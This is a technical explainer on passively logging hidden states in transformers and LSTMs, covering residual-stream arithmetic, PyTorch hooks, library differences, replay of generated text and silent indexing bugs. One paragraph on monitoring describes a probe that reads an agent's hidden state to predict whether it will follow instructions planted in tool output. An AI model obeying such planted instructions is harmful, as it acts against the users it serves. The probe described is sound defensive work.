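# Recording hidden states in transformers and recurrent networks without intervening

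## What is a hidden-state trace, and what makes logging passive?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations. Each step produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that later steps use. These intermediate vectors are the network's hidden states. They are called "hidden" only because they are neither input nor output, and anyone who runs a network on their own machine can copy them. A trace is the ordered sequence of hidden states from one run.

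Transformers, the design behind current large language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass all of them through a stack of layers. Recurrent networks, an older design, read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. The software work of copying out a vector is much the same for both, but the vector's meaning depends on the rule that produced it.

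### The transformer update

A transformer language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. Call this h(0,t) for the token at position t. Layer l then computes:

```
a(l,t)   = Attention_l( Norm(h(l,1)), ..., Norm(h(l,t)) )
m(l,t)   = MLP_l( Norm(h(l,t) + a(l,t)) )
h(l+1,t) = h(l,t) + a(l,t) + m(l,t)
```

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update this way for a whole sequence, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) adds the token index. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention is the only part that uses information from other positions. It compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and returns a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a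 "feed-forward network") works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it is two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector again, multiplies it by an output matrix, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

The update changes the h terms only by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. They also point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices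 to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no general reason to expect the 17th number in a logged vector to mean anything by itself.

Because the form is additive, subtracting consecutive logged states gives a(l,t) + m(l,t), layer l's total contribution at that position. Subtraction cannot divide that contribution between attention and MLP, so separating them requires recording at least one of them as well. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the component updates and the summed state as two different places to observe a model, with more information in the updates.

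All of this assumes pre-norm, in which Norm is applied to the input of each part. The original transformer normalized after the addition (post-norm), so its h(l+1,t) is a rescaled sum and subtraction no longer returns the layer's contribution. The field moved to pre-norm for training reasons. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which make a high learning rate unstable, and that pre-norm avoids this. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers have replaced post-norm and pre-norm is a prevalent choice, although its hidden states can grow exponentially over the layers. A newer variant, Peri-LN, normalizes both the input and the output of each part. The addition still holds there if one counts the normalized output as the contribution.

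Another exception is the parallel block in Google's PaLM model. Liang and colleagues note that its MLP reads the same state as its attention, so the intermediate sum h(l,t) + a(l,t) is never used as an input. A smaller problem is that papers number states differently. Csordás and colleagues have layer l turn state l into state l+1, while Liang and colleagues have block l produce state l, so the output of layer 12 is h(13) in the first paper and h(12) in the second.

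### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A plain recurrent network has one update rule and applies it at every step:

```
h(t) = F( h(t-1), x(t) )
```

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and F contains all the trained weights. F is the same at every step, whereas each transformer layer has its own weights. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) builds F by adding "context units" to an ordinary network. These hold an exact copy of the previous step's hidden values and feed them back in with the new input. Papers differ on the index here too. For example, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams et al., 2019) uses h(t+1) for the state that x(t) produces.

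The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a second memory vector, the cell state c(t). In the form that PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation gives for this widely used software library, with each pair of bias terms merged into one, a layer computes:

```
i(t) = sigmoid( W_i x(t) + U_i h(t-1) + b_i )     input gate
f(t) = sigmoid( W_f x(t) + U_f h(t-1) + b_f )     forget gate
g(t) = tanh(    W_g x(t) + U_g h(t-1) + b_g )     candidate values
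o(t) = sigmoid( W_o x(t) + U_o h(t-1) + b_o )     output gate
c(t) = f(t) * c(t-1) + i(t) * g(t)
h(t) = o(t) * tanh( c(t) )
```

The star means multiplication entry by entry. The sigmoid function returns numbers between 0 and 1, so each gate scales the values it multiplies. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result appears in h(t).

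An LSTM needs both its hidden state and its cell state to compute the step from t to t+1, and the hidden state alone can be a poor guide to the cell state. For example, if a unit has an old cell value of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −1, its new cell value is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. With that same cell value, the hidden value is 0.086 if the output gate is 0.1 and 0.776 if the gate is 0.9.

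The starting state is also part of the run. PyTorch sets h(0) and c(0) to zero unless the user supplies other values, whereas Elman set his context units to 0.5.

### A grid and a line

A transformer trace has two axes, layers and positions. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each token has 97 states, including the embedding, and a 100-token text gives a grid of 9,700 vectors. Alammar (2021) draws such a grid in *Finding the Words to Say*, with a row for each layer and a column for each generation step. Each cell shows the rank that the model's output layer would give the chosen token at that layer.

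The trace of a one-layer recurrent network has only a time axis, with one vector per step (two for an LSTM). Stacking recurrent layers brings back the layer axis. Each layer's hidden state at step t is the input to the next layer at step t.

The cells in the two grids depend on each other differently. In the stacked recurrent network, each cell depends on its left-hand neighbor in the same layer, so the steps have to run in order. A transformer cell depends only on cells in the layer below, at its own position and earlier ones, so when the text is already given, the model can compute a whole row at once. When a transformer generates new text, the token selected at the top of one column also becomes the input at the bottom of the next.

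### A worked example

The smallest useful recurrent network has a state of one number:

```
h(t) = tanh( 0.5 h(t-1) + x(t) ),   h(0) = 0,   inputs 1, 0, 0
```

Step 1 gives tanh(1) = 0.762, step 2 gives tanh(0.381) = 0.363, and step 3 gives tanh(0.182) = 0.180. The effect of the single nonzero input falls by roughly half at each step. A passive log of this run consists of those three numbers, the inputs, and the starting state. Now suppose someone stops the run after step 2, overwrites 0.363 with 0.8, and lets the run continue.

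| Step | Input | Logged state | State after overwriting step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.8 (overwritten) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.380 |

Step 1 is unaffected because it had already happened. Step 3 changes from 0.180 to 0.380, and any later steps would change too. The last column correctly records a different run from the original.

### What counts as passive

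Passive logging means copying hidden states out of a run without altering any value the network later uses. Intervening means changing a hidden state during a run to see what changes downstream.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in describing an add-on for vLLM, a popular engine for serving language models. It separates passive programming, which saves selected internal states "while keeping the model generation intact", from active programming, which alters those states. Its main example of active programming is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a layer's hidden states to push the output toward some behavior.

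The definition above is slightly stricter than theirs because it concerns values rather than generation. A small change to a hidden state can shift every output probability and still leave the same token most likely, so the text would be the same even though the run was not passive. Leaving the weights unchanged is not enough to make a run passive. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which sorts interpretability methods into observation and intervention, at one point describes observational methods as working without modifying the model's parameters, but activation steering, which is an intervention, doesn't modify them either.

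Activation patching is a popular form of intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations with cached ones from a run on a different input and observing how the output changes. The cached activations are a passive log, so patching requires passive logging first.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) specify which cells of the transformer grid a patch affects. They took short stories about family relations, changed one relation word (swapping a brother for a father, say), and then restored a single cell from the original story's trace. All lower layers, all earlier positions and the rest of the patched layer stay as they were. The model recomputes the higher layers at the patched position and all later positions. This is the same pattern as in the scalar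 example, with a second axis added. One forward pass records the entire grid, but patching every cell takes a separate pass for each, so Curth and colleagues had to restrict their patching to a subset of models and examples.

An experiment can combine logging with intervention. Csordás and colleagues logged the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed a prompt, then ran the same prompt with one layer skipped and logged it again. Copying the states didn't change the computation in either run, but only the first trace describes the model as it normally runs. Each log therefore needs to include whether the run was modified.

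### Three borderline cases

A gradient gives the rate at which one value would change if another changed slightly. Computing it happens after the forward run and doesn't change the run's values, so it is passive as long as nobody uses the result to update the weights. The gradient can be used to predict the effect of an intervention. In the scalar network, the derivative of h(3) with respect to h(2) is 0.5 × (1 − 0.180²), or 0.484. For an increase of 0.1 at step 2, this predicts a shift of 0.048 at step 3, which matches the actual shift. For the larger change from 0.363 to 0.8, it predicts 0.211, and the actual shift is 0.200. Maheswaranathan and colleagues use the matrix version of these derivatives, the Jacobian, to approximate how an LSTM responds to each word. Csordás and colleagues also compute integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a reference input to the real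 one. This requires evaluating the model at inputs that were not part of the recorded run.

Training a probe on saved states is passive. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states, and training it changes only the probe's weights. The process would stop being passive if the training signal also changed the network's weights, or if the probe's output were fed back into a hidden state.

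**Evaluating F at states that never occurred.** Anyone with the weights can compute F for any state. In the scalar network, F(2, 0) = tanh(1) = 0.762, even though no update can produce a state of 2, because tanh stays between −1 and 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues evaluate F this way when they search for fixed points, states that the update leaves almost unchanged. No run is under way, so this is neither an intervention nor logging. The results describe F, while the trace shows whether the network comes near such states in use.

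### Why people log

Analysis is the oldest of the common reasons for recording hidden states, and Elman's paper has an early example. He trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences. He then froze the weights, ran the stream through again, ignored the predictions and saved the hidden vector at every word, about 27,000 in all. When he averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages, they fell into nouns and verbs, with the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, although nothing in the input encoded those categories.

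Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging might create such clusters even in a network that had learned nothing, because words of one category tend to follow similar words. Elman then clustered all the individual vectors and found that none fell in another word's branch. This partly addresses the concern, but a more direct check would be to log an untrained network on the same input, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues later did in their own study.

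Debugging is another use, and probably a very common one. An engineer who moves a model from one software library to another can feed both versions the same input and compare their states layer by layer. The first layer where the states differ by more than rounding error is the place to look for the bug. The same procedure finds the layer where a value first overflows.

In monitoring, a program reads the hidden states while the model is in service. Ko and colleagues demonstrate one use with agents, which are models that act by calling outside tools. Before the model acts, a probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates how likely the next action is to follow instructions that someone planted in a tool's output. The usual alternative is a second model that inspects the text going in and out. If the operator blocks an action because of the probe's score, the recording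 is still passive, but the system around the model is intervening.

Finally, people log hidden states to train smaller models. The small model learns to match the large model's hidden states at chosen layers as well as its outputs, which gives it far more numbers to learn from per token. The two models usually differ in width, so the training includes a linear map between their hidden states. Csordás and colleagues fitted similar maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model to see which layers correspond, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best.

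## How is a transformer recorded layer by layer?

All of these uses depend on an accurate copy of the states. People usually copy the states of an openly published transformer in one of three ways. They set the library that loads the model to return its states, manually attach small functions to the model's parts, or use a research library that attaches the functions for them. All three methods copy the same numbers when used correctly. The usual mistake is to copy from a slightly different place than intended, and the software rarely reports an error.

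### The built-in option

Most people who run open language models load them with Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face that runs on PyTorch. One argument makes a model return its hidden states along with its normal output:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "Qwen/Qwen3-8B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()

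ids = tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt")   # 5 tokens
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**ids, output_hidden_states=True)

len(out.hidden_states)         # 37, for a model with 36 layers
out.hidden_states[12].shape    # (1, 5, 4096)
```

Calling `eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training and would otherwise make two recordings of the same text differ. `torch.no_grad()` stops PyTorch from keeping the information it needs to compute gradients, and doesn't change any values.

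The model returns its hidden states as a tuple, which is a fixed list. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs* reference page for version 5.10.2, the tuple has one entry for the output of the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. Each entry has three dimensions: the number of texts in the batch, the number of token positions, and the width of the state.

In older versions, each model's own code gathered these entries as it looped over the layers. According to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, the library now attaches forward hooks instead, which are functions that PyTorch calls each time a chosen part of the model has produced its output. Each model lists the classes of layer to record. This new method can lose data when someone swaps a layer for a custom version, such as a quantized one, because the list still names the old class and the hooks never fire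 on the replacement. The standard loading function updates the list for any replacement that the user has registered, but someone who builds a model by hand has to call `patch_output_recorders` themselves.

The built-in option is enough for many purposes, but it returns only the states between layers, so it can't separate an attention output from an MLP output.

### Forward hooks

PyTorch organizes a model as a tree of modules. A transformer block is a module, and so are the attention and MLP inside it. Hooks work on any of them:

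```python
log = {}

def save(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        x = output if torch.is_tensor(output) else output[0]
        log[name] = x.detach().clone()
    return hook

handles = []
for k, block in enumerate(model.model.layers):
    handles.append(block.register_forward_hook(save(f"block {k}")))
    handles.append(block.self_attn.register_forward_hook(save(f"attn {k}")))
    handles.append(block.mlp.register_forward_hook(save(f"mlp {k}")))

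with torch.no_grad():
    model(**ids)

for h in handles:
    h.remove()
```

The line with `detach()` and `clone()` is the one people most often get wrong. `detach()` returns the same numbers without their gradient history, which would otherwise stay in memory for as long as the log does. But the detached tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers) still shares its memory with the original. If the model later adds to the original in place, the log will hold a later state under an earlier name. `clone()` prevents this by making a separate copy. Moving the tensor from a GPU to the CPU also makes a copy, but calling `.cpu()` on a tensor already on the CPU doesn't.

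In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models handle damaged prompts, Garg and Beck (2026) clone and detach every tensor their hooks capture, except in an analysis that needs gradients. There, the hook leaves the tensor attached and sets PyTorch to keep its gradient.

It also matters that the hook above returns nothing, because PyTorch replaces a module's output with any value that a forward hook returns. *Model hooks*, a page in the fastai documentation, lists changing a layer's input or output as one use of hooks. So a logging function that rounds its copy to save space and then returns that copy intervenes in the model's computation.

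The final loop removes the hooks. If a user reruns the registration code in a notebook without first removing the old hooks, both sets run, and hooks that append to a list record every state twice.

A pre-hook, which PyTorch calls just before a module runs, can record some useful values that no module outputs. In Llama and Qwen, for example, the block's code computes the sum h(l,t) + a(l,t) and passes it to the block's second normalization module. A pre-hook on that module can copy the sum.

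Selecting modules by rule helps with larger jobs. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, check every module's name and type and attach a hook to each match. They train decoders that turn intermediate states into next-token predictions, with six hook points in every layer plus the embedding and the final normalization. Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, therefore has 482 hook points, compared with 81 entries in the built-in tuple. At that size, the software for distributed training wraps the model in extra modules, which their code has to unwrap before the names match. The software can also split a module across devices, and reading the state then requires gathering the pieces first.

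### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

Hand-written hooks depend on the names in each model's code. For example, GPT-2's blocks are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how a research library can hide these differences, either by reimplementing every architecture under one set of names or by wrapping the original code.

TransformerLens was the main example of reimplementation. Its `HookedTransformer` class was a separate transformer into which the library loaded published weights. This gave every model the same hook names, but each new architecture needed its own adaptation, and the rewritten code could differ slightly from the original. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in tests on Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error in the output scores had a standard deviation of around 0.002. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts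 model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. A tiny error can send a token to different MLPs, and the difference then grows.

By default, `HookedTransformer` also deliberately altered the weights in ways that left the predictions the same but made the internals easier to analyze. One of these changes was centering. LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, subtracts a vector's mean before rescaling it, so the mean has no effect on later calculations and the library removed it in advance. For example, the state (3, 1, 2) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1, 0) when centered. LayerNorm gives the same result for both vectors, but the first has length 3.74 and the second has length 1.41. A researcher who compared state lengths between centered and uncentered logs would therefore find a large difference that has nothing to do with the model.

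NNsight takes the wrapping approach. It runs the original Hugging Face code and lets the user refer to any module inside a tracing block. This preserves the model's exact behavior but also its naming. nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the modules to a common scheme, and Dumas reports that it works on more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families. Recording the output of block 5 takes a few lines:

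```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")
with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    h = model.layers_output[5].save()
```

Dumas presents the choice between consistency and exactness as a basic trade-off in the field's tools, and nnterp as a way around it. For TransformerLens, his description applies to the versions before 3.0. In version 3.0, TransformerLens switched to wrapping. Its new `TransformerBridge` keeps the native Hugging Face model, and one adapter per architecture maps that model's parts onto a common set of components with uniform hook points. The old class still works but, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove it. The new route looks like this:

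```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The capital of France is")
h = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]
```

The hook name in the last line is a legacy name that still works through a layer of aliases, described in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*. By default, however, the bridge doesn't change the published weights, so its states match Hugging Face's and not those of the old class. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old numerics. Anyone comparing a new recording with one made before version 3.0 needs to make that call or record the old runs again.

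Differences in numerical precision can also cause mistakes. The bridge loads models in 32-bit by default, as the signature in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers module* shows, but people commonly run large models in 16-bit.

So all three libraries now wrap the original code, and the old trade-off has mostly disappeared for new work. They still depend on Hugging Face, whose changes can break a wrapper. Dumas acknowledges that nnterp may lose access to attention weights if a new Hugging Face release renames the internal variable it reads them from.

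### Which state is "layer 12"?

Papers and software differ in how they number layers. Python counts from 0, so `layers[12]` is the thirteenth block. Entry 0 of the built-in `hidden_states` tuple holds the embedding, so the output of `layers[12]` is at `hidden_states[13]`. "Layer 12" could therefore mean either `hidden_states[12]` or `hidden_states[13]`.

With blocks numbered from 0, and L for the number of blocks, the quantities in the transformer update are in these places for a Llama-style model:

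| Quantity | Entry in the tuple | Where a hook can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, h(0,t) | `hidden_states[0]` | input of `layers[0]` |
| Attention output, a(l,t) | none | output of `layers[l].self_attn` |
| Sum after attention, h(l,t) + a(l,t) | none | input of `layers[l].post_attention_layernorm` |
| MLP output, m(l,t) | none | output of `layers[l].mlp` |
| Block output, h(l+1,t) | `hidden_states[l+1]`, except perhaps for the last block | output of `layers[l]` |
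| Last block's output after the final normalization | often `hidden_states[L]` | output of `norm` |

The last entry in the `hidden_states` tuple is the least predictable. According to Hugging Face's page on model outputs, `hidden_states[-1]` may not match the separate `last_hidden_state` field, because some models normalize or otherwise process the final state before returning it. In Llama-style models, the library has usually put the normalized state in the last slot, so the tuple doesn't include the raw output of the last block. Subtracting the last two entries then doesn't give the last layer's contribution, because only one of them is normalized.

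vLLM, the serving engine, follows the other convention. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* explains that a user can save the last layer's output by passing the number of layers as a layer id, and that these states do not go through the output norm. State 36 of Qwen3-8B can therefore be two different vectors depending on which tool recorded it. The difference is more than one of length, because the final normalization also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which changes the vector's direction.

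Module names don't reliably show what a hook will record either. In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` receives the residual stream after the attention output has been added. In Gemma 2, the module with the same name receives the attention output before the addition, because Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each part as well as its input. A hook copied from one model to the other would run without an error but record a different quantity. In GPT-2, a hook on the token-embedding module misses the position vectors that the model adds next, so it is safer to record h(0,t) at the first block's input.

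The choice between these hook points can affect a study's conclusions. Garg and Beck trained small transformers with attention but no MLPs to continue number sequences, and recorded each layer both at the attention output and after the residual addition. They then patched states from clean sequences into runs on corrupted ones. At the corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the patch's effect traveled along the residual path and little came from the attention output, so recording only attention outputs would have missed most of it. Their small models are also post-norm, so a "layer output" in them is not a plain sum, as it is in Llama 3, which they also study.

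### What a log of generated text contains

Recording is more complicated when the model generates text. Generation begins with prefill, one pass over the whole prompt, and continues with decode, in which each pass processes only the newest token. The model caches each token's keys and values, the vectors that later positions use to attend to it, but not its hidden states. With this cache, the model doesn't need to process earlier tokens again.

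Suppose the prompt has 5 tokens and the model generates 3 more:

| Pass | Tokens that go in | Positions recorded | Token that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefill) | 1 to 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 (decode) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 (decode) | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The finished text has 8 tokens, but the log has states for only the first 7. The last forward pass produced token 8, and no later pass took it as input, so the model never computed states for it.

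In Transformers, the `generate` function returns a tuple of tuples, with one outer entry per pass and one inner entry per depth:

```python
gen = model.generate(**ids, max_new_tokens=3, do_sample=False,
                     output_hidden_states=True,
                     return_dict_in_generate=True)

[step[12].shape[1] for step in gen.hidden_states]              # [5, 1, 1]
h12 = torch.cat([step[12] for step in gen.hidden_states], 1)   # (1, 7, 4096)
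```

Joining the passes like this works only with the cache on. With the cache off, every pass processes the whole text so far, so the passes cover 5, 6 and 7 positions. The same line of code then produces 18 states, most of them duplicates.

States are also easy to attach to the wrong token. The model chooses token 6 using the state at position 5, and the state at position 6 doesn't exist until token 6 has been fed back in. A researcher studying what the model had computed when it chose a word therefore needs the state one position before that word.

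In the Hugging Face forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a commenter recommends reporting whether a study uses the state that chose a token or that token's own final-layer state. In a small check on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, they found only moderate cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between the two. The result is informal, but near-identical states would be surprising, since they belong to different positions and predict different tokens.

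### Replay

It is often simpler to let the model finish and record afterwards. The user feeds the complete sequence of tokens back in as if it were a prompt, and one pass returns the states at all 8 positions, including the one that generation never computed:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    rep = model(gen.sequences, output_hidden_states=True, use_cache=False)

rep.hidden_states[12].shape    # (1, 8, 4096)
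```

This works because causal attention lets a state depend only on its own position and earlier ones. Tokens 7 and 8 therefore don't affect the states at position 6 at any layer, and the replayed state there matches the one the model had while generating, apart from small rounding differences. Sampling doesn't change this, because the text already contains the tokens that were sampled.

The argument fails for a model such as BERT, where every position attends to the whole text and adding a word changes all the states. It also fails if someone steered the model during generation, unless the replay applies the same changes at the same places. A few long-context models scale position information differently once the text exceeds a certain length. Replaying a long text through one of these models applies the long-text scaling to early positions that the model originally processed with the short-text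 scaling.

The replay has to use the token ids, the integers that the model received and produced, because converting them to text and back does not always return the same sequence. A model can write "London" as two tokens, "Lon" and "don", where the tokenizer would encode it as one. The replayed sequence is then one token shorter, and every later position shifts by one. Chat models also use special tokens to mark turns or the end of reasoning. Decoding to text often drops these, and encoding the text again may add a second start-of-text token.

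Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used replay in *Therefore I am. I Think* to study when a reasoning model decides whether to call an outside tool. They generated the reasoning with vLLM, then ran a full forward pass over the prompt and the continuation, with hooks on the residual stream after each layer. They took the states just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end. They justify the procedure with the causal-attention argument.

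They then trained linear probes to predict from a single state whether the model would call a tool. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above a randomly chosen case without one. Before the model had written any reasoning, AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

This finding depends on reading the states at the correct positions. The earliest state they use is just before the first reasoning token, so a replay that is one position late would read a state that already includes part of the output. They describe each stored run as the generated text plus a set of token positions, such as the start and end of the reasoning. These positions stay correct only if the replay splits the text into exactly the same tokens as the original run.

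### Failures that raise no error

Until version 4.54 of Transformers, a Llama or Qwen block returned a tuple whose first item was the hidden state, and hooks therefore read `output[0]`. From 4.54 on, the block returns the tensor directly. Indexing a tensor with `[0]` is legal, but it selects the first text in the batch. For a batch of 32 prompts with 5 tokens each, the same code now gives:

| Code in the hook | Block returns a tuple | Block returns a tensor |
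|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | all 32 prompts | the first prompt only |
| `output[0][0]` | the first prompt | the first token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | the last token's state for each prompt | one coordinate at each position of the first prompt |

A script that averages `output[0]` over every dimension except the state's width still produces a vector of the right size, but the average now covers only one of the 32 prompts. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't say how many. nnterp runs tests whenever it loads a model, checking among other things that module outputs have the expected shapes. Dumas reports that these tests caught the change on the first day, though he calls them sanity checks rather than a guarantee. The simplest protection in a hand-written hook is to accept both forms, as the `save` function does.

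The built-in `hidden_states` field is normally a tuple with one tensor per layer, but some custom models put a single tensor there to save memory, according to NVIDIA's *model output utils*. `hidden_states[-1]` then returns the hidden states for the last text in the batch instead of the last layer's hidden states.

Padding causes errors when a batch contains texts of different lengths. The software extends the shorter texts with dummy tokens. The attention mask stops real tokens from using them, but the model still computes their states, and these are recorded too. If a 3-token text shares a batch with a 5-token text and is padded on the right, its last two positions are padding. Taking `[:, -1]` then returns a meaningless vector for that text, and an average over all positions includes two such vectors.

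Garg and Beck pad on the left, so the last position is always a real token. But left padding shifts the other tokens' indices, and in a plain forward pass the model may number positions from the start of the padding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so its states would change unless the user supplied the correct position numbers. Like many others, Garg and Beck use the end-of-text token as the padding token, so token ids alone can't always distinguish padding from a real end of text. The attention mask therefore needs saving too.

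Gradient checkpointing can also make hooks fire twice. It saves memory in training by discarding intermediate values on the forward pass and recomputing them when they are needed for the gradients. Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that hooks run during both computations and may count every state twice. They fix this with a flag that is on during recomputation and makes the hook return immediately. Whether the duplication is harmful depends on how the log stores its data. A dictionary with one slot per layer overwrites each state with what should be the same values. A list doubles in length, and its second half usually runs from the last layer to the first, because training computes gradients in that order.

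### Checks before keeping a log

Most of these mistakes show up on a single short prompt. The most informative check is to compute the model's output scores, the logits, from the last logged state and compare them with the real ones:

```python
last = out.hidden_states[-1]
torch.allclose(model.lm_head(last), out.logits, atol=1e-3)
torch.allclose(model.lm_head(model.model.norm(last)), out.logits, atol=1e-3)
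```

If the first comparison succeeds, the last entry already includes the final normalization, but not if only the second succeeds. If both fail, either the state was recorded at the wrong place or the model changes its scores further, as Gemma 2 does by capping them. States recorded in 16-bit precision or by another engine need a looser tolerance.

A correct last state does not prove that the others are correct, so a few more checks are worth making:

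- The log has L + 1 entries, or one per hook, and each has the expected number of texts, positions and coordinates.
- The hook on `layers[k]` gives the same values as `hidden_states[k+1]` for every block except possibly the last.
- In a pre-norm model, the logged attention and MLP outputs add up to the difference between consecutive states, within rounding.
- Changing the last token of the prompt leaves the states at all earlier positions unchanged.
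- A short text gives the same states alone as it does in a batch with a longer one, once the padding positions are removed.
- Replaying a generated text reproduces the states from generation at every position they share, and adds one more at the end.
- The logits are the same with the hooks attached and without them.

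## How is a recurrent network recorded step by step?

In PyTorch, a recurrent network is often harder to record than a transformer with dozens of layers, even though it uses the same weights at every step. This is because the library normally runs the whole sequence in one operation and returns only some of the states it computed.

### What PyTorch returns

PyTorch's standard recurrent modules are `nn.RNN` for the plain network, `nn.LSTM`, and `nn.GRU`. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a relative of the LSTM that has gates but no separate cell state. Here is a two-layer LSTM reading a sequence of 100 items:

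```python
import torch
from torch import nn

lstm = nn.LSTM(input_size=10, hidden_size=20, num_layers=2).eval()
x = torch.randn(100, 1, 10)      # 100 steps, 1 sequence, 10 inputs per step

with torch.no_grad():
    output, (h_n, c_n) = lstm(x)

output.shape    # (100, 1, 20)
h_n.shape       # (2, 1, 20)
c_n.shape       # (2, 1, 20)
```

According to PyTorch, `output` contains the last layer's hidden state at every step, while `h_n` and `c_n` contain every layer's hidden state and cell state at the final step only. That leaves large gaps:

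| | Hidden state, steps 1–99 | Hidden state, step 100 | Cell state, steps 1–99 | Cell state, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | missing | `h_n[0]` | missing | `c_n[0]` |
| Layer 2 | `output[:99]` | `output[99]` and `h_n[1]` | missing | `c_n[1]` |

The run computes 400 state vectors but returns only 103 of them to the user. A one-layer RNN or GRU returns every state it computes in `output`, which leaves out only the starting state.

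People often misread these outputs. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to retrieve hidden states for all time steps in LSTM*, one reply claims that `output` covers only the last time step, and another corrects it. The `batch_first` option adds to the confusion because it swaps the first two dimensions of `output` but not of `h_n` or `c_n`.

The missing states never reach Python. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.rnn*, the plain network's forward method passes the whole sequence, all the weights and the number of layers to a lower-level function in one call. On an NVIDIA GPU, the work usually goes to cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. Its fused kernel, a GPU program that combines many operations, handles all the steps together. According to a reply in the thread *What would be an easy way of retrieving the LSTM output*, the kernel behind `nn.LSTM` doesn't return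 the intermediate activations. A forward hook on `nn.LSTM` doesn't capture them either, because it runs once, after the whole sequence, and receives the same three tensors as the user.

### Looping over the steps

The simplest remedy is to give the module one item at a time. The "final" state of a one-item sequence is the state after that item, so `h_n` and `c_n` now cover every layer at every step:

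```python
state = None                     # PyTorch starts from zeros
hs, cs = [], []

with torch.no_grad():
    for t in range(len(x)):
        _, state = lstm(x[t:t+1], state)
        hs.append(state[0].clone())
        cs.append(state[1].clone())

hs = torch.stack(hs)             # (100, 2, 1, 20): step, layer, sequence, unit
cs = torch.stack(cs)
```

A reply in *How extract all hidden state outputs instead of last hidden state output* suggests either feeding the network one item at a time in a loop or looping over `nn.LSTMCell`, a module that computes one step of one layer. The one-item loop works on a trained network unchanged, but `LSTMCell` requires copying the weights into new modules. PyTorch's example for `LSTMCell` appends only the hidden state at each step, so someone who copies it for logging needs to append the cell state too.

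The `clone()` calls matter in loops that reuse memory. The PyTorch source includes a short Python example of what `nn.RNN` computes, and a 2024 version of it omits this copy. The example writes each new state into one tensor, `h_t`, and appends `h_t[-1]` to a list. Indexing a tensor this way doesn't copy it, so running the example as written would give the last step's state for every step. The library never runs this code, but someone writing a logging loop might well start from it.

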